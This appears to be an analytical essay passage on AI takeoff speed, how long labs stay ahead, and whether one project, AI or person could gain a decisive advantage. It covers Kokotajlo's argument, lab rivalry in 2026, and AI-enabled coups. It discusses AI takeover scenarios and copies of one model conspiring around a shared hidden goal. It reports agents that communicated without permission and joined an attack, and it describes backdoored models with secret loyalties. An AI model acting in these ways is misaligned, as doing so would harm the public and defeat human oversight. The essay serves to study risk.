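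Researchers answer differently when the question describes the feedback loop. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. One question presented the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in less than five years. More than half of those who answered it gave the argument at least about an even chance of being broadly right. The two views are consistent, since technology could advance ten times faster without machines that greatly surpass people at everything. But the wording probably also affected the answers, because a plausible argument in the question makes the conclusion easier to imagine.

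Forecasters, like the researchers, have leaned toward a slow takeoff. On the prediction site Metaculus, they gave it a 69% chance by Christiano's test. According to Astral Codex Ten, that figure had fallen by about 4% after people read his exchange with Yudkowsky. All these answers date from before AI began to solve famous open problems in mathematics, and few respondents had seen an AI do its own research.

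## Whether a decisive lead needs a sudden jump or an AI to hold it

A gradual takeoff, which most of those forecasters expected, might still produce a single winner. Two companies can go through it a few months apart, and a few months may come to matter much more than they do today. AI Impacts, however, wrote that one party could "arguably" gain a decisive strategic advantage only after a large discontinuity, and Bostrom thought several projects would probably share a slow takeoff.

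### Six months at ten times the speed

Daniel Kokotajlo made this argument years before he co-wrote *AI 2027*. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still thought there was at least a 30% chance that one project, or one AI, would become able to take over the world.

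If one company is six months ahead of another, its lead is normally worth half a year's progress. If the whole industry moves ten times faster, the same six months are worth five years of progress at the old pace, even though neither company has made a sudden jump. That would be like the gap between the models of late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, and those of late 2026.

Kokotajlo used military history to estimate how big a lead would be decisive. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have been about a ten-to-one favorite in a war against the entire world of 1910. He concluded that a great power thirty years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world at several points in the industrial era. If technology advanced ten times as fast, a three-year lead should be enough, and at a hundred times as fast,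 about four months.

By that standard, the six-month lead in the example is far too short. It would equal thirty years only if progress were sixty times as fast. Kokotajlo estimated that a six-month lead equals 15 to 150 years, but his range of speeds gives 5 to 50.

The thirty-year figure is also a guess. The United States had far better weapons than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but won neither war. But in the 2014 discussion under KatjaGrace's post on decisive advantages, a reader pointed out that Cortés and Pizarro each conquered an empire with a few hundred men. Others replied that these conquests depended heavily on European diseases and large numbers of local allies. Kokotajlo later answered that an AI would have local allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between groups of humans, with the AI advising one side and somehow ending up in charge. An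 AI might therefore need a smaller lead if the people it faces are already fighting each other.

### Keeping the lead

Hanson had objected that a winner would have to outgrow the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answered that the winner would only need to keep its own discoveries secret while using everybody else's. For example, if the world publishes 1,000 useful ideas in a year, and the leader has 20 more that it keeps secret while its closest rival has 15, the leader can use 1,020 ideas and the rival can use 1,015. The leader is ahead even though it produced only about 2% of the ideas.

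However, the leader has to keep its secrets. Kokotajlo did not expect leaks and spying to speed up tenfold just because research did, since they would still depend on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but built its first bomb four years after the United States did. Britain failed to keep its early industrial machinery to itself, but it had to guard a whole economy for decades, whereas an AI company has to guard one organisation for a few years.

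The atomic bomb is a poor guide to what happens when someone steals a finished AI model. Soviet scientists who had the American designs still had to produce the plutonium, but a thief who copies a model needs only enough computers to run it and can use it the same day. However, the thief may not understand how to improve the model, and if progress is fast enough, it will soon be out of date.

A company that keeps its discoveries to itself also gives up the money it could earn by selling them. Kokotajlo thought this was bearable, because DeepMind was then losing about a billion dollars a year and its parent company kept covering the losses. But the world economy was growing slowly at the time. If AI made the economy double every year, investors whose wealth stayed the same would have only an eighth of their former share after three years, and competitors that had sold their products could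 outspend them. A company can avoid some of this loss by selling its model's answers without selling the model, although competitors can learn from the answers. Governments are in a better position, because their tax revenue grows with the economy.

Finally, rivals might join forces against the leader. Kokotajlo expected this to be difficult because he thought AI research depended mainly on a few gifted people talking face to face. That was a reasonable view in 2019, but progress now depends so heavily on chips that an alliance could do the leader a lot of damage by withholding them. He also argued that a successful alliance would be another project with a decisive lead, controlled by only a few people. This is true, but twenty governments that have to agree on each step are less likely to abuse such a lead than one company's board.

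### The mistake in the argument

A different objection changed Kokotajlo's mind. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), he wrote that his original argument was wrong because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with one measured in time.

He explained the difference with two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they remain three seconds apart. If most of the acceleration instead comes from a strong wind blowing on both cars at once, the distance grows only slightly, and because both cars are going much faster, the second needs much less than three seconds to cover it. Published research and better chips are like the wind because they speed up everybody.

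To see how much this matters, suppose that one company again leads by six months, and that progress speeds up from one year's worth per year to ten and stays there. Some of the speedup comes from secret work that each company does for itself, the second six months after the first, and the rest comes from research that both can use.

| Share of the acceleration from secret work | Leader's advantage, in years of progress at the old pace | Time the rival needs to catch up to where the leader is now |
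|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 6 months |
| 50% | 2.75 | about 14 weeks |
| 10% | 0.95 | about 5 weeks |
| 0% | 0.5 | about 18 days |

Kokotajlo's original argument fits only the top row. If a tenth of the acceleration comes from secret work, the leader's advantage nearly doubles, but it is still less than a year of progress at the old pace. He came to think that a strong automatic force works against a decisive advantage whenever many projects contribute to progress.

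He still held a weaker form of the conclusion. He thought one company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Suppose it kept that research secret while everyone else shared the other 70%. If progress were ten times as fast as now, the company would gain three years on its rivals every year. A thirty-year lead would take a decade to build, or one year if progress were a hundred times as fast as now. Its rivals would shorten the lead whenever they rediscovered something it knew.

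A decisive lead therefore does not require a sudden jump, but one organisation must do a large part of the world's research and keep the results to itself for long enough. That is much more plausible once AI does the research, because a company can put hundreds of thousands of its own models to work without publishing anything or hiring people who might leave for a competitor. The models of automated research in the previous section mostly estimate the speed of progress, but the number of winners also depends on how many companies automate their research at about the same time.

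### How far ahead the leaders are

At the end of 2026, no company has a clear public lead, since the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI are roughly tied on Epoch AI's index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested them and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

Google is close behind the two leaders. In October its best model scored 166 and theirs scored 169, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. At the recent rate of progress, a three-point gain takes about eleven weeks.

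Who is ahead also depends on the test. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put Anthropic's model first and OpenAI's second. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, put OpenAI's first on a test of eleven fields, from chip design to law, but found it bad at software engineering. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, had found a similar split in OpenAI's previous model. For a takeoff, the most important lead is in AI research itself, and a general score can hide that lead by averaging it with results in other fields.

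Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show how long an ability takes to spread beyond the leading companies. For each major open model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a proprietary model had first reached the same score. Several open models were two to six months behind at release. On 3 December, the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Anthropic had reached 93 days earlier. The delay is longer in cybersecurity, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which compares the best open model with its closed competitors.

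These leads are small by Kokotajlo's thirty-year standard. A 93-day lead would be decisive only if progress were almost 120 times as fast as it is now, and a one-week lead only if it were more than 1,500 times as fast. At the fiftyfold pace in *AI 2027*, a 93-day lead would equal less than thirteen years of progress at today's rate. But Kokotajlo based his figure on ships, planes and whole economies. Thirteen years of AI progress at today's rate might give a company a greater advantage than thirty years of improvements in battleships gave a navy.

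### What the companies have not released

All these comparisons use publicly available models, so they may miss a lead inside a company. If one company releases a model two weeks after finishing it and another waits four months, two equally capable models released on the same day were finished about three and a half months apart. Raschka likewise noted that companies may have had private models that reached the scores he compared before their public models did.

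Companies also hold back some abilities. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI would release its Astra model widely but at first let only trusted testers use its most powerful cybersecurity abilities. A customer who compares the public versions would learn little about what the company's staff can do with its models.

The most striking example came on 5 December, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the American government, and wrote that the weaknesses did not immediately threaten the public or affect the country's newer standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

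This was a big step up from July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on two algorithms, one of them in a deliberately weakened form. The attacks put no system in use at risk.

Both companies found such weaknesses within months of each other, which is good evidence that neither was far ahead. In the 1970s, by comparison, British government cryptographers had public-key encryption to themselves for several years. But the two AI companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders cannot tell whether one was ahead by a day or by several months. They also cannot rule out that a third organisation found such weaknesses first and kept quiet.

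The case also shows how a lead can lose its value without anybody catching up. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the newer standards by mid-2027. Once they have, a rival who discovers the same weaknesses will not be able to use them against those systems. Defenders who hear about a threat in time can protect themselves without matching the attacker's AI, at least when the remedy already exists, as it did here.

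### One AI or thousands of copies

The founding texts often describe a single AI with one set of goals. A company today would be more likely to run thousands of copies of its best model at once, and it is not obvious whether to count them as one agent or many. Copies with different goals would be more like Hanson's economy, in which nobody is in charge. If the copies act together, they could hold a decisive lead much as one AI would.

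In the 2014 discussion, a reader compared a superintelligence to a large island with a lot of internal trade hidden from the rest of the economy. On this view, the number of parts in the system matters little, as long as they share with each other what they keep from outsiders.

The best reason to treat copies as one agent is that they have the same training. If that training gave one copy a hidden goal, it gave all of them that goal. They may also make the same decision without discussing it, because each can expect the others to reason as it does. This would make a conspiracy much safer for them than for people. If each of ten plotters has a 10% chance of reporting the others and they decide independently, there is a 35% chance that nobody reports the others. With a hundred plotters, the chance is less than one in 30,000. If they all make the same decision, the chance is 90% however many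 there are.

The counterargument is that a model's behaviour depends on its instructions and what it has seen, as well as its training. A copy checking code for faults has a different task from the copy that wrote it. Companies can retrain copies for different customers, restrict what they say to each other and reward them for reporting misconduct. Copies that work for months on separate projects will also build up different records of what they have learned.

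In August 2026, METR found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated had communicated without permission, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on another company. Separate agents can evidently coordinate in ways their owner never intended, but this does not make them a single mind with lasting goals. If many of them refuse to take part, the owner has a better chance of finding out and stopping the rest.

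AIs may not need a common origin to act together. In his 2021 review, Kokotajlo thought the most plausible disaster might be a version of Christiano's second story, in which many AIs fail at once. In a later comment, he described powerful AIs joining a new coalition and overthrowing the old order, as people do in a revolution.

Obedience could unite the copies more reliably than any hidden goal. If every copy does what the head of the company tells it, thousands of them can all work towards his purpose even though they have no common plan of their own.

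### When a person holds the lead

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argued that a small group, or even one person, could seize control of a country using AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They thought the most likely plotters were heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy. Davidson had studied takeoff speeds before he worked on coups, as the interviewer noted in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

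They described three ways in which AI could make this possible:

- **Loyalty to the person in charge.** A president who wants to ignore an election result needs soldiers and officials to go along, and some of them may refuse. If AI does their jobs and obeys only him, he no longer has to persuade them.
- **Secret loyalties.** Someone inside an AI company could train a model to serve him while it appears to serve everybody. If that model helps to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and an army might buy them without knowing.
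- **Exclusive access.** A few senior people in a company or government could have the strongest AI to themselves. They could use it to plan, persuade and hack their way to more power until they were able to stage a coup.

The last of these draws most on the founding argument, but puts a person in the AI's place. Davidson and his colleagues looked at how power could become concentrated both between AI projects, the old question of who wins the race, and within the leading ones. Even if a company is only two weeks ahead of its competitors, its chief executive could have 100,000 copies of its best model working for him while the country's legislators have none.

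Obedient AI would also remove one of the restraints Bostrom lists, conspirators' fear of each other, because a plotter could use AIs he trusted instead of human accomplices.

A coup can succeed with a much smaller lead than the one in the founding texts. Bostrom's winner has to overpower the whole world, but a coup leader has to overpower only those in his own country who would stop him. A head of state with an obedient army of machines might not need a lead over other countries. He could buy the machines from one of the country's AI companies even if those companies were all level. A close race between companies, like the one in 2026, therefore does little to prevent this kind of coup, though it makes exclusive access harder to keep.

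A coup could also be a step towards a decisive lead. Kokotajlo's review quotes Christiano as agreeing that a major country might pull ahead of the others technologically and eventually win a war easily. Christiano doubted that a company could do the same. Kokotajlo replied that he imagined a company taking over the American government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some skulduggery, not fighting it, and that the company's own AIs would most likely have taken over the company first. A person who took over the government instead would gain the army, the taxes and the legal power to shut down competitors, none of which a company has.

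To reduce the danger, Davidson and colleagues recommended that AI companies enforce rules against misuse, check their models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several groups. They also wanted governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If each supplier has a 5% chance of selling a secretly disloyal system, a government with one supplier has a 5% chance of putting all its critical systems under disloyal AI. With four suppliers, the chance that at least one is disloyal rises to about 19%, but the chance that all four are falls to one in 160,000. Using several suppliers therefore helps a lot if the honest systems can stop a disloyal one, but much less if each supplier runs something vital by itself. It would not help if every supplier openly built AI that obeyed the president.

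The argument assumes that the AI will obey somebody. The strongest reply is therefore the one Yudkowsky gave about terrorists in 2004, that an AI nobody can control is useless to anyone who wants power. A general might use such an AI to seize the capital and find the next day that it no longer obeyed him. If any AI able to defeat a modern state would be uncontrollable, plotters are just another group that might start a catastrophe by accident.

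That reply is convincing about superintelligence if alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky thinks, but less convincing about the weaker systems that come first. An AI could be good enough at hacking and planning to help win a coup in one country without being able to defeat its own users, and it might need to obey them for only a few weeks. A slower takeoff will give plotters more time to use such systems.

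Plotters would only have to believe that their AI was loyal, even if they were wrong, and ambitious people in a hurry may be easy to convince. They would also have a reason to get rid of the staff who test and monitor the AI, who are the most likely to notice the plot. If they did, and the AI turned out to have goals of its own, the people best placed to stop it would be gone.
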